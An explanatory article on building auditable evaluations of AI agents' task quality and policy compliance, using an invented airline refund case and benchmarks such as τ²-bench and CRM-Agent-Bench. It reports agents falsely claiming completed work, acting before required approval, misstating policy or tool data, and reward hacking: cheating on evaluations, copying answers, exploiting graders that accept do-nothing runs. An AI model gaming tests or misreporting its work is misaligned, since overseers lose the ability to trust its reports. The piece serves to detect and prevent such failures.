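# Designing auditable evaluation of AI agents' output quality and policy compliance

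## What an auditable evaluation of an AI agent is

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools such as a customer database or an email service. Companies and public bodies use agents to answer customers, change bookings, write code and move money. An agent's operator, the organisation that runs it and answers for it, tests whether its work is good enough and whether it follows the operator's written rules. In an addendum on agents to its AI technical standard, the Australian Government requires its agencies to address both, by measuring how often agents complete their tasks and ensuring that the agents' actions are compliant and safe. Such an evaluation is auditable when someone who was not there can later check how each verdict was reached.

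### Grading an agent and grading an answer

To grade a single answer, a grader needs the question, the answer and some standard of correctness. An agent produces more to examine because it works in a loop, in which the model picks a tool, the tool returns a result, and the model uses that result to choose its next step. The harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools, usually writes the log. A run is one attempt at one task, and the trace is the ordered record of the run's messages, tool calls, arguments and tool outputs. The end state is the condition of the database, files or other systems when the run ends.

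What an agent tells a customer can differ from what it has done. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its run by saying the flight is booked, but what counts is whether the reservation exists in the database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that reported a $686 refund when the database had no record of one.

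Checking only the end state can also miss failures. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) divides an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating, of which only writing changes the database. An agent can therefore look up a stranger's booking or misinform a customer about the rules and still leave the same end state as an agent that did neither. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents on simulated phone calls, points out that a final snapshot also cannot show whether the agent reached that state through a prohibited action.

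### One refund

An invented airline uses an AI agent to handle refunds. Version 4 of its refund policy has two rules. A supervisor must approve any refund above 200 dollars before the agent pays it, and the agent must tell the customer about any fee. A customer cancels a 300-dollar ticket that carries a 45-dollar cancellation fee.

| Time | Event | Who records it |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | The customer asks to cancel and get the money back | Harness |
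| 14:03 | The agent looks up the booking: fare 300 dollars, fee 45 dollars | Harness |
| 14:04 | The agent requests approval for a refund of 255 dollars; the request is pending | Harness, approval system |
| 14:05 | The agent cancels the booking and pays 255 dollars | Harness, booking system, payment system |
| 14:06 | A supervisor approves the refund | Approval system |
| 14:07 | The agent informs the customer of the refund and of the 45-dollar fee | Harness |

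The end state is correct. The booking is cancelled, the right amount is on the customer's card, and an approval is on file. But the agent broke the approval rule by issuing the refund one minute before the supervisor approved it. If the supervisor had refused, the money would already have been sent. Whether the agent followed the fee rule depends on how the rule is read, because the policy doesn't say when the agent must mention the fee. The customer learned of it only when it was too late to change their mind.

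### From the policy to the audit

Somebody has to turn the policy into criteria, which are statements that are true or false of a run and count towards pass or fail. This is difficult because even a rule with an exact threshold can be ambiguous. If refunds "above 200 dollars" need approval, two sensible people can disagree about whether the rule applies when a 240-dollar fare less a 45-dollar fee gives a refund of 195 dollars.

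Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, searched for gaps like this in τ²-bench, a public benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. In seven of its 50 airline tasks, the correct outcome depended on a point where the policy allowed more than one defensible reading. In one of them, the policy provides for compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" a booking. Agents treated the change or cancellation as a precondition and withheld the compensation, but the expected answer was based on the more lenient reading, so all 12 runs failed. Which readings count as defensible is partly Cao's own judgement, but the benchmark's maintainers independently revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven. However, they did not change the policy text, and they chose opposite answers for two tasks under the same clause. According to audits that *PolicyBank* (2026)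 draws on, some expected answers contradict the written policy outright. Correcting the answer fixes that problem, but an ambiguous clause needs a clearer policy or a grader that accepts more than one outcome.

Next, the run has to resemble real work. In the retail part of τ²-bench, the tools themselves reject most steps that the policy forbids, and Cao found no retail task whose score suffered from ambiguity. If the airline's test copy of the payment system refuses unapproved refunds but the live system allows them, the test will never reveal the 14:05 payment. Data left over from earlier runs can also distort a result. Anthropic found that Claude gained an advantage on some tasks by reading the change history from previous attempts.

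Graders sometimes pass bad runs and sometimes fail good ones. The second error is called a false fail. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. An Anthropic researcher then found, among other faults, that the grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. After the faults were fixed and the model was run in a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%.

A false pass is the opposite, and the refund above may be one. The airline task in *AppSci-Bench* (2026), adapted from τ²-bench, awards its score if the database ends in exactly the expected state and the agent has communicated every required fact. A language model also grades policy compliance, but that grade does not count toward the score. The 14:05 payment would pass, as it would under a check that required an approval request and a payment in any order. Cao and colleagues used a language model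 as the grader and found violations in 27 to 78% of the runs that an earlier version of the benchmark had counted as successes.

Reviewers then read traces to find out whether the agent or the grader caused a failure. Anthropic's staff do not take a score at face value until someone has read the traces. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports on tools that search large numbers of traces for measurement faults, including runs in which a model cheated on the test. A reviewer who opens only the failed runs will miss the refund, because the grader passed it.

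Everything after that depends on what the operator stored. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data that came back, so an auditor can tell that something happened but can't reconstruct what. The paper also proves that if the record lacks even one field on which a rule depends, no number of other logged events makes that rule checkable. For example, if an approval log had dates but no times, an auditor could not check the airline's approval rule for any refund that a supervisor approved on the day of payment.

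The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and government bodies, recommends in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that evaluators keep full logs of the tested model and of any model that graded it. It also recommends recording the model version, provider, exact code version and settings, because the logs may mean little later without them.

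The auditor comes last, perhaps a year later, and can re-grade only from the records that still exist, so the policy must be kept too. If the airline has since raised its threshold to 300 dollars and overwritten the old text, the 255-dollar refund will appear to comply, even though it broke the policy in force at the time.

### What assurance practice contributes

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, governs engagements in which a practitioner gathers evidence to judge a statement about something other than past financial accounts against stated criteria, then reports a conclusion. Two of its preconditions also apply to evaluating AI agents. Before accepting the work, the practitioner must determine that the criteria are suitable and must expect to be able to obtain the evidence needed to support the conclusion.

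To be suitable, criteria must be relevant, complete, neutral, understandable and reliable. Relevant criteria bear on the decisions of the people who will use the report, and complete criteria omit nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results. Vague descriptions of expectations, such as "the agent handles refunds responsibly", are not suitable. Two practitioners would have a fair chance of agreeing on whether an agent met a more specific criterion, such as "no payment above 200 dollars precedes a supervisor's approval of the same refund". Anthropic arrived at almost the same test from an engineering perspective. It considers a task good if two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict on it.

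The standard recognizes that expected records may be unavailable because the practitioner arrived too late, they had already been deleted under the retention policy, the information systems were inadequate, or the responsible party restricted access. Agent logs can be unavailable for any of these reasons. The standard also requires the parties to agree on their terms in writing. The practitioner may not accept a change to those terms without reasonable justification and, if the terms change, may not disregard evidence from before the change.

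Fixing criteria in advance is largely compatible with how engineers build evaluations, which is to run the agent, read the traces, discover that the grader is wrong and rewrite it. The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lets evaluators refine their prompts, settings and scoring rubrics, provided that they document each change and its reason. They should do this tuning on data separate from the data behind the reported results. Under this approach, evaluators can revise the criteria as often as they like, but must fix them before the runs whose results they report.

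### The auditable claim

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, turn these preconditions into a definition. A claim about an agent is auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it and who writes each one, and the decision rule. The claim must specify all of these before anyone reaches a verdict, and the records must be obtainable. The definition includes who writes the records because trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it.

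The claim "Our agent follows the refund policy" names a policy but not its version, and it omits the other details an auditor needs. An auditor could work with a claim in the following form.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Refund policy, version 4: a supervisor must approve any refund above 200 dollars before the agent pays it; the agent must tell the customer of any fee |
| Actions and period | Every refund that the agent paid from 1 to 31 October 2026 |
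| Records and writers | Traces (the harness, under the agent team); approval log (the approval system, under customer service); payment log (the payment system, under finance) |
| Decision rule | Match every refund in the payment log to a trace. If the sum paid out exceeds 200 dollars, the approval log must hold an earlier approval for the same booking and amount. If the trace shows a fee, a message to the customer in the same run must state its amount |

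The new claim is narrower than the old one. It covers a single month, specifies that the 200 dollars are the sum paid out, and allows a mention of the fee after the payment. A customer advocate might well dislike that last choice, but can now see it and object to it.

Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts on a claim that an agent complied with a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish at least one authentic action within the claim's scope that violated the policy. If the violation is an omission, such as a missing approval, the log that should contain the missing item must be complete for the period. The claim is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and each action conformed. Otherwise, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

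The refund at 14:05 alone therefore contradicts the October claim, provided that the clocks of the payment and approval systems agree, since the margin is one minute. If the airline had lost its approval log for that afternoon, an auditor could not determine whether the same payment broke the policy and would be wrong to report a violation. If the payment log held 901 refunds but there were only 900 traces, the auditor could not call the claim supported until the extra refund was explained.

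This rule is severe. An airline with one late approval in 900 refunds gets the same verdict as one with 300. Professional assurance also considers materiality, which means whether an error is big enough to matter to the report's users. Zhao and colleagues deliberately leave out materiality, sampling and the auditor's independence. An operator that wants to claim 99% compliance needs a decision rule, written beforehand, that includes that threshold. Zhao and colleagues have not tested the method. Their worked case, about an agent that sends emails, uses records constructed for teaching, so the definition is supported so far by argument and by the practice it borrows from.

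### Good conduct, good evidence and three disagreements

An evaluation can be auditable even when the agent performs badly. If an agent pays before approval and leaves complete records, anyone can confirm the bad result. But the evaluation can't produce a result for an agent that did everything right if its log has no times. For this reason, Nian and colleagues distinguish between auditability, auditing and accountability. Auditability is a property of the system, which has to produce and preserve enough trustworthy evidence. Auditing is reconstructing behaviour from that evidence. Accountability, the goal, is being able to determine whether the system complied and who was responsible if it did not.

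Evaluation designers disagree on three choices, the first of which is what counts as a pass. Anthropic finds it often better "to grade what the agent produced, not the path it took", because agents find valid routes that designers did not anticipate. Cao and colleagues would disqualify a run that reached the right end state through a violation. For tone or clarity, which database checks and written rules don't assess well, evaluators use a rubric, a list of quality criteria that a person or a model applies to the output.

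Another question is who should review the failures and how independent that person should be of the team that built the agent. Anthropic considers occasional human review sufficient once an automated grader is robust. The IAASB standard involves at least three parties: the one responsible for the subject matter, the practitioner who examines it and the intended users of the report.

People also disagree about which records to keep. The government network's guidance favours keeping the full logs. Zhao and colleagues put more weight on a second record, from a system that the agent does not control. They would limit this record to the fields that the decision rule needs, and restrict who may see it and for how long.

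## The case for checking the final result with code

Anthropic's advice to grade what an agent produced is easiest to follow when a program can do the grading. To check whether the airline's agent cancelled a booking, the program looks up the booking and returns a pass or a fail. It returns the same verdict every time for the same database, so an auditor with a saved copy of the database and the grading code can repeat the check later without asking anyone what they meant. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) favours database comparison for this reason, calling its success criteria unambiguous and free of subjectivity. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark that gives agents copies of business software, defines success as whether the expected change happened, however the agent made it.

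A person still has to decide what the right end state is, but they do this once, before the run, and write the decision down in a form that others can read and dispute. The agent's own account of its work doesn't change what the database holds.

### Agents that report work they did not do

That last advantage matters a lot. Advani collected 9,876 graded runs by eight model families from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench. The grading code had marked 1,730 of them as failures. In 616 of those failures, or 36%, the agent's closing message reported an action that had not happened, which Advani calls false success. In 753 the agent admitted that it could not finish or handed the customer to a human, and the other 361 were ambiguous. False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers.

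Advani found these cases by searching the closing messages for phrases such as "successfully" and "all set". Human readers agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200. The count is still probably somewhat too high, because a phrase search cannot check each claim against the database. An agent that truthfully reported a refund but got a seat change wrong could be counted among the 616. Some of the runs marked as failures may also have been correct, but rejected because of errors in the answer key.

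A second test doesn't rely on the phrase search. In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps, agents end a run by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field. Of 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, agents wrote "success" in 1,425 (76%). This rate doesn't show how often current agents do this, because the test used older models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, and Advani left out two agent designs that always write "success". But it does show that false claims of success aren't confined to polite closing messages.

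In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, where the simulated customer has a phone and can check whether the repair worked, false success made up 3% of failures, compared with nearly half in the airline and retail tasks. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because it rests on 15 cases in a single domain.

Advani tested whether five language models, each with several prompts, could catch the false claims by reading the trace. The measure was the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, which is 50% for random guessing. The best combination of model and prompt reached 64%, and giving the model the full task specification didn't help. The models tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the work was complete.

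### How the comparison works

The company Sierra released τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, in June 2024. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong et al., 2025) kept τ-bench's two main checks unchanged. For an airline task, the grading works as follows.

1. The task's author writes the customer's request and a list of the actions that a correct agent would take, with their arguments.
2. The harness loads a fresh copy of the database. The agent talks to a simulated customer and calls tools until the conversation ends.
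3. The grading code loads another fresh copy and carries out the author's actions on it.
4. The code compares the two databases and gives a 1 if they match exactly and a 0 if they don't.
5. The code searches the agent's messages for the facts that the task requires, such as an amount, and gives another 1 or 0.
6. The score is the product of the two numbers.

For the invented airline, the author's list of actions would be to cancel the booking and pay 255 dollars, and the required fact would be the 45-dollar fee. The run with the 14:05 payment meets both conditions and scores 1.

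An agent can look up a booking twice, or ask its questions in an unusual order, without harming the result. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared τ-bench runs with successful reference runs. Each additional mismatch in the number of actions that change the database cut the odds of success by 55 to 96%, depending on the model and domain. For actions that only read the database, the largest cut was 19%. Some of this difference follows from the grading method, since τ-bench checks the final database and reading doesn't change it.

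For the telecom tasks, Barres and colleagues replaced the exact match with assertions, small functions that each test one condition, such as whether the customer's mobile service is connected. Assertions accept every repair that works, whereas an exact match fails a run over a harmless difference in the database. But assertions miss any damage that nobody thought to test for, which an exact match would catch because it detects any stray change to the database.

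When an agent writes a program, the usual check is a unit test, which calls one function with a known input and compares the result with the right answer. If the airline's agent had written the refund software, a unit test might call the refund function with a fare of 300 and a fee of 45 and check that it returns 255. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, works this way on real problems reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent submits a code change, and the harness applies it and runs a set of tests.

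A test covers only the inputs its author thought of. A refund function that returned 255 for every booking would pass the test above. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that in SWE-bench Verified, whose tests people had vetted, agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks with code that did not fix the problem. The paper also re-examines KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors on random inputs. Its tests varied the numbers in the input but never the shape of the data, which inflated the share of programs judged correct by about 31 percentage points.

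### Contracts for required and forbidden changes

Code can also check the order of events and detect forbidden attempts that the system stopped, if the grader reads the trace as well as the end state. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) does this for 555 customer-service and sales tasks at the software company Salesforce. Each task has a contract, a list of checks drawn from six families: required actions, their arguments, their order, the content of the reply, the end state, and anything forbidden. Forbidden items can be actions, arguments (such as another customer's account number) or changes to protected records. A run succeeds only if it passes every check in its contract.

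The families catch different faults. In one run, an agent put a 15.50-dollar purchase through twice. The reply was fine and the right actions happened in the right order, but the end-state check failed the run because the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155. The families also count attempts differently, since a required action counts only if it succeeded, while a forbidden one counts even if the tool rejected it.

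Of the 555 tasks, 165 include prohibitions. Banerjee and colleagues ran 16 systems on these tasks, for a total of 2,640 runs. The agent passed every check on forbidden actions, arguments and records in 91.2% of the runs, but passed the full contract in only 66.8%. In the remaining 644 runs, about a quarter of the total, the agent broke no listed prohibition but got some other part of the job wrong. An operator that reported only the first figure would give full credit to an agent that did nothing.

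A contract for the 300-dollar ticket could look like this. The test would need a simulated supervisor that approves the refund after a short delay. The last two columns show the grades for the run described earlier and for an agent that never acts or replies.

| Check | What the code tests | Payment at 14:05 | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required actions | The agent requested approval, cancelled the booking and paid one refund | Pass | Fail |
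| Arguments | The request and the payment both name this booking and 255 dollars | Pass | Fail |
| Order | Every refund above 200 dollars has an approval with an earlier time | Fail | Pass |
| End state | The booking is cancelled and its refunds total 255 dollars | Pass | Fail |
| Protected records | All other bookings and payments are unchanged | Pass | Pass |
| Forbidden arguments | No call names another customer's booking, even a call that the system rejected | Pass | Pass |
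| Reply | A message to the customer states the 45-dollar fee | Pass | Fail |

The late approval now fails the run. The airline can also use the order check outside the test, on every refund it pays in October, because the check needs only the payment log and the approval log. Most of the other rows depend on an answer key. Somebody had to work out beforehand that the right refund for this ticket was 255 dollars, and nobody does that for live customers.

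A contract checks only what its author included. Only 200 of the 555 contracts in CRM-Agent-Bench check the end state, and 45 protect records from change. If the contract for the duplicate purchase had been one of the other 355, the agent would have passed. The 91.2% therefore measures compliance with the listed prohibitions, and a policy usually contains more than anyone lists for one task.

The grading also uses a language model, which decides in 402 tasks whether the reply contains what it should. Banerjee and colleagues give the model only the customer's instructions, the criteria and the agent's visible messages, and its verdict cannot override a failed code check.

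An agent's results can also vary between runs even when the grading is repeatable. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had the highest success rate, passed 480 tasks in each of two rounds, but 30 tasks had a different outcome the second time.

### When a pass does not mean success

Zhu and colleagues give two conditions an agent test must meet. Task validity means an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability the test is supposed to measure. Outcome validity means the grader reports a pass if and only if the agent succeeded. They turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity.

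Their best-known example is an agent that returns empty responses. It passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The empty responses passed because 38% of those tasks are requests that the agent should turn down, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The correct end state for these tasks is an unchanged database, which an agent can reach by doing nothing. The grader is right about the database in each case, but its check doesn't show whether the agent knew the rule, which is what the task was meant to test.

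Answer keys can be wrong too. Cuadron and colleagues found a retail task in τ-bench whose key exchanged an item for an identical one, although the policy requires a different option. They also rejected an airline key that issued a compensation certificate without first changing or cancelling the booking. That seems to be the clause that Cao considered open to two readings, so even people who audit answer keys don't always agree on which ones are wrong. The airline *Benchmark* page of HAL, Princeton University's agent leaderboard, reports results on only 26 of the original 50 tasks, leaving out those with wrong keys, unclear descriptions or past dates that made the request impossible.

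Sierra has since repaired many of the tasks. The third version of its benchmark, which Barres dates to 18 March 2026, includes corrections from Amazon, Anthropic and others. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement lists corrected expected actions, resolved ambiguities and tighter criteria. The *tau3 bench* entry in the documentation for EvalScope, an evaluation tool, reports more than 75 task fixes.

The announcement doesn't mention the do-nothing agent, and correcting individual keys would not stop it from passing. The airline task in *AppSci-Bench* still uses the τ²-bench rule, under which an agent that does nothing passes any task where the database should stay the same, unless the task also requires the agent to tell the customer something.

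Strict code checks can also fail correct work. In one AppWorld experiment, many agents finished a task correctly but then submitted a short report when the grader expected no answer. *Harness as a Language* (2026) reports that 14.9% of tasks failed for this reason alone. With clearer instructions about the final submission, only one of 1,251 agents made the mistake. If Advani's AppWorld sample contains runs like these, they are counted as false successes even though the agents' claims of success were true.

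Anyone can re-run the check only while the things it depends on stay the same. OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, used live websites in some of its tasks. When Zhu and colleagues examined its 46 Chrome tasks, changes to those sites had broken 13 of them, and the grader was understating one agent's success rate by 28 percentage points. An operator that wants repeatable verdicts has to freeze the test environment and store it with the grading code.

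### Passing without doing the task

The faults described so far were accidents, but an agent can also look for a way to score highly without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BenchJack, an automated auditor that searches a benchmark for flaws that allow this, then demonstrates them by running the official evaluation. They tested it on ten popular benchmarks for coding, web browsing, desktop use and similar work. It reached near-perfect scores on nine without solving any tasks, and reported 219 separate flaws across all ten.

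This shows what a system can do when told to look for openings. It doesn't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary runs, though some do. Wang and colleagues cite the evaluation organisation METR, which saw two 2025 models, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cheat unprompted in more than 30% of evaluation runs. They also cite a coding model that copied about a quarter of its correct SWE-bench answers from the project's history.

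Most of the flaws are in how the tests were built, so I don't read these results as a case against code grading in general.

 The checklists of Zhu and of Wang and their colleagues recommend largely the same defences.

The easiest safeguard is to run a do-nothing agent on every task before testing a real one. Wang and colleagues treat any score above zero as a flaw. Suppose the airline adds a second task in which the supervisor refuses the refund. The correct end state then contains no payment, so the do-nothing agent matches it. The contract can prevent this by also requiring the approval request and a message telling the customer about the refusal.

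A reference solver is a program that carries out a known correct solution. If it doesn't get full marks, either the task or the grader is broken. Banerjee and colleagues ran such a solution for each of their 555 tasks. Barres and colleagues also checked that each telecom task stays unsolved until the last step of its solution, which guards against assertions that pass too early.

A reference solver can't detect a wrong answer key, though. In τ-bench the grader builds the expected database from the task author's actions, so a solver that repeats those actions always passes, even in the task where they exchange an item for itself. Somebody who knows the policy has to read the key and should also ask which other end states are acceptable, because Zhu and colleagues want the grader to accept every state a successful agent could reach.

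The third defence is to isolate the agent from the grading. The agent should have no access to the expected answers, the tests or the grading code, and the operator should copy the agent's work out of its environment and grade it elsewhere. The operator should also delete anything left over from earlier runs. Zhu and colleagues found that SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, stored its tests where the agent could access them, so an agent could score 100% without completing any job.

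It is hard to isolate an agent from its grader after a benchmark has been built. When Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch the flaws in existing benchmarks, almost all the original exploits stopped working, but a fresh audit found new ones. The share of vulnerable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, which already had sound foundations, such as a strong separation between agent and grader. Three rounds of patching brought that share below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained vulnerable because the agent and grader share an environment, and patching the code cannot separate them.

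## The case for checking every step against the written policy

A grader who checks the steps as well as the end state would fail the airline's $255 refund. On this view, breaking a rule is a failure even when the result is correct, because the same conduct will eventually produce a wrong result. The approval rule exists to stop refunds that a supervisor would reject, and it was only luck that this refund wasn't one of them.

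Many rules concern order, consent or disclosure. An agent may have to get approval before a payment, get the customer's consent before a change, or warn about a fee. The final database rarely shows whether the agent did so. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) sorts the requirements in τ²-bench's policies by what a checker would have to see. Code could check 14 of the 43 airline requirements from the arguments of the call that changes the database. The other 29 depended on the conversation or on the results of earlier tool calls, as did all 28 retail requirements and 49 of the 50 in telecom. Someone else might split the clauses differently, but most requirements would probably still need more than the call's arguments.

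### Turning a clause into a verifier

A verifier is code that uses the trace or the end state to check whether one criterion is met. The first step in writing one is to break the policy into single rules. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), a paper on in-car assistants, splits compound clauses until each rule has one condition and one remedy. The next step is to identify each rule's trigger, required condition, timing and exceptions, and to find the fields that record them.

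| Part | Approval rule, version 4 | Fields needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent pays a refund above 200 dollars | Payment log: booking, amount |
| Required condition | A supervisor has approved that refund | Approval log: booking, amount, decision, approver's role |
| Timing | The approval comes before the payment | Times in both logs |
| Exceptions | None | Text of version 4 |

The predicate, the condition that the code tests, follows from the table:

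```
for every refund payment p where p.amount > 200:
    there is an approval a such that
        a.decision = "approved"
        a.role     = "supervisor"
        a.booking  = p.booking
        a.amount   = p.amount
        a.time     < p.time
        no earlier payment has used a
```

For the 14:05 payment, the verifier finds no earlier approval and returns a fail.

Matching the booking and the amount matters as much as comparing the times, because without those lines an approval for another customer's refund would pass the check. *VIGIL* (2026) builds a rule language from the same elements: a pattern that picks out steps, a form that puts them in order, and a variable that ties two steps to the same value. The last line of the predicate stops an agent from paying twice on one approval. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) treats customers' confirmations the same way, so each change to the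 database uses up the confirmation that authorised it.

The predicate still fails if an agent pays the 255 dollars as two refunds of 127.50, because neither would trigger the rule. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows like this, which satisfy every individual check and still break the policy. The airline can catch them by adding up all refunds for a booking. But version 4 refers to "any refund above 200 dollars", so adding them up is an interpretation that the policy's owner should adopt first.

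A verifier also needs a rule about which sources to trust for facts. Yu and colleagues take facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, not from the agent's claims. Some policy rules depend on facts that the agent never sees. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) gives examples such as who an email's recipient is and where a document came from. The evaluator then has to get the fact from another system, and if no system has a record of it, the evaluator cannot decide whether the agent complied.

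### Testing the verifiers

A long policy takes days to convert by hand, so operators are likely to have a language model draft the rules. *Willful Disobedience*, by Sharma, Barke and Zorn, presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks traces against them. Model-drafted rules need testing. Yu and colleagues had a model read the τ²-bench airline policy five times, which produced 79 candidate rules. About 37% had structural defects, such as depending on an argument that the tool doesn't take. After repairs, rejections and the merging of duplicates, 10 rules remained. In retail, the model turned a clause about first authenticating the customer into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform the authentication.

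Other faults are in what a rule means, and only real runs expose them. A telecom clause requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned it into a rule banning payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time they are appropriate. Yu and colleagues found the error by applying the rule to recorded runs that had passed the benchmark. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those runs.

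NOMOS blocks actions while the agent works, but an evaluator can use the same test before grading. The airline would keep a small set of runs with known verdicts: a refund approved before payment, one approved afterwards, one never approved, and one of exactly 200 dollars. Each rule record in NOMOS also quotes the policy sentence it enforces, so an auditor can compare the code with the clause without guessing which clause the programmer meant.

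### Rules that need judgement

Code can check whether the approval rule was followed because every part of the rule is a number, a time or an entry from a fixed list. *Agentproof* (2026) expressed 15 policies from six domains in seven simple forms, including a rule that a human must review an email after the agent drafts it. But the policies were hand-picked, so this doesn't show what share of an ordinary company's rulebook could be expressed this way.

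The fee rule is harder to check. A search for "45" would accept a message telling the customer that the 45-dollar fee doesn't apply, and miss one that spells the number out. Consent raises the same problem, since someone has to decide whether "do whatever you need to" is a yes. Kang and colleagues count 14 of the 28 retail requirements as depending at least partly on the dialogue. At least one of those needs no judgement, because it limits the agent to a single tool call per turn, which code can count.

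Most such rules can be split into a part that code can check and a part that needs judgment. *Sapien* (2026), a policy language for agents, uses code to check conditions about order and data, and a model to check conditions written in ordinary language. For the fee rule, code would look up the fee, collect the agent's messages and compare their times. A person or a model would then judge whether any of these messages tells the customer about the fee. An auditor can repeat the code checks exactly and has only that one judgment to reconsider.

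### Violations behind successful runs

Cao and colleagues built their Procedure-Aware Evaluation to measure what the end-state grade misses. It applies four integrity checks to each run.

| Check | What it asks | A violation they found |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | Did the agent's actions follow the rules? | Changed a booking's destination, which the policy forbids |
| Policy faithfulness | Did the agent describe the rules correctly? | Told a customer about a 48-hour free cancellation window that doesn't exist |
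| Execution consistency | Do the agent's claims match its actions? | Never made a transfer that the customer had agreed to |
| Data faithfulness | Did the agent report the tools' data correctly? | Quoted a total of 282 dollars when the data implied 542 |

Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, all since superseded, on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with four trials per task. GPT-5 also graded the runs. It received the policy, the expected outcome and the full transcript, and had to identify the turn at which each violation occurred. The study still counted a success only if the run passed all four checks and two more, on whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered their questions.

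| Agent | Retail: original success | Retail: after the checks | Airline: original success | Airline: after the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

The share of runs counted as successes that contained at least one policy violation ranged from 27% for GPT-5 to 78% for Mistral's airline runs. In retail, Mistral beat Kimi before the policy checks were applied but lost to it afterwards. The share of retail tasks that GPT-5 passed in all four trials fell from 58% to 24% with the checks, and no other result was higher.

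Some of these violations were in what the agent told people. In one run, a customer claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up the account and found a regular membership, but then handed the case to a human colleague with a note describing the customer as a Gold member. The run passed because the database hadn't changed. In another, Kimi booked the right flight but told the customer it left at 5 p.m., when the tool's output gave 11 p.m.

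The reliability of the percentages depends on the grader. Cao and colleagues read all 131 flagged airline successes by hand and confirmed 124 of them. The confirmation rate was about 94% or 95% for each of the three agents, so GPT-5 doesn't seem to have wrongly flagged its competitors' runs more often than its own. But a hand check of flagged runs can't show how many violations the grader missed, and any leniency towards its own runs would show up as missed violations. The two service checks accounted for only 2 to 11% of the errors in the confirmed cases, depending on the agent, so they don't explain the result, at least in the airline tasks.

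The same reading exposed three flaws in the benchmark. Some tasks left out legitimate actions an agent might take, and some had two success criteria that contradicted each other. The simulated customer also sometimes ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, before the agent could carry it out.

One case combined all three. A customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that couldn't be cancelled. GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel it, change it or add insurance, then offered a new booking for $186, which the policy permits. The customer accepted, but the simulator ended the conversation before the agent made the booking, so the run passed. If the agent had had one more turn to complete the sale, the database would not have matched the answer key and the run would have failed, even though the task's written criteria required only that the old booking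 stay unchanged.

A newer model shows a similar gap. In a study by Kang and colleagues, two authors independently wrote rules for the order of steps in 40 telecom tasks, such as diagnosing a fault before trying to fix it, and then reconciled their versions. Of GPT 5.4's runs that reached the right outcome, only 35.4% followed every applicable rule, although they satisfied 86.4% of the individual checks. A single missed step is enough for a long repair to count as noncompliant. Kang and colleagues were also testing their own product for guiding agents through procedures, which gave them an interest in finding such failures.

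### Checks that the agent skipped

An agent can also get the right result without checking whether it was allowed to act. Suppose a customer asks to cancel a booking "made this morning", and the policy allows cancellation within 24 hours. If the agent takes the customer's word and the customer is honest, the cancellation is within policy even though the agent never checked the booking time. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a four-step method to look for runs like this in a corrected version of τ²-bench's airline tasks.

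1. Find each call in the trace that changes data, such as a cancellation.
2. Run the guard code for that call, which a language model has written from the policy, with the same arguments.
3. Whenever the guard code looks something up, search the earlier part of the trace for the same lookup or another that returns the same information.
4. If there is none and the end state is correct, count a near miss.

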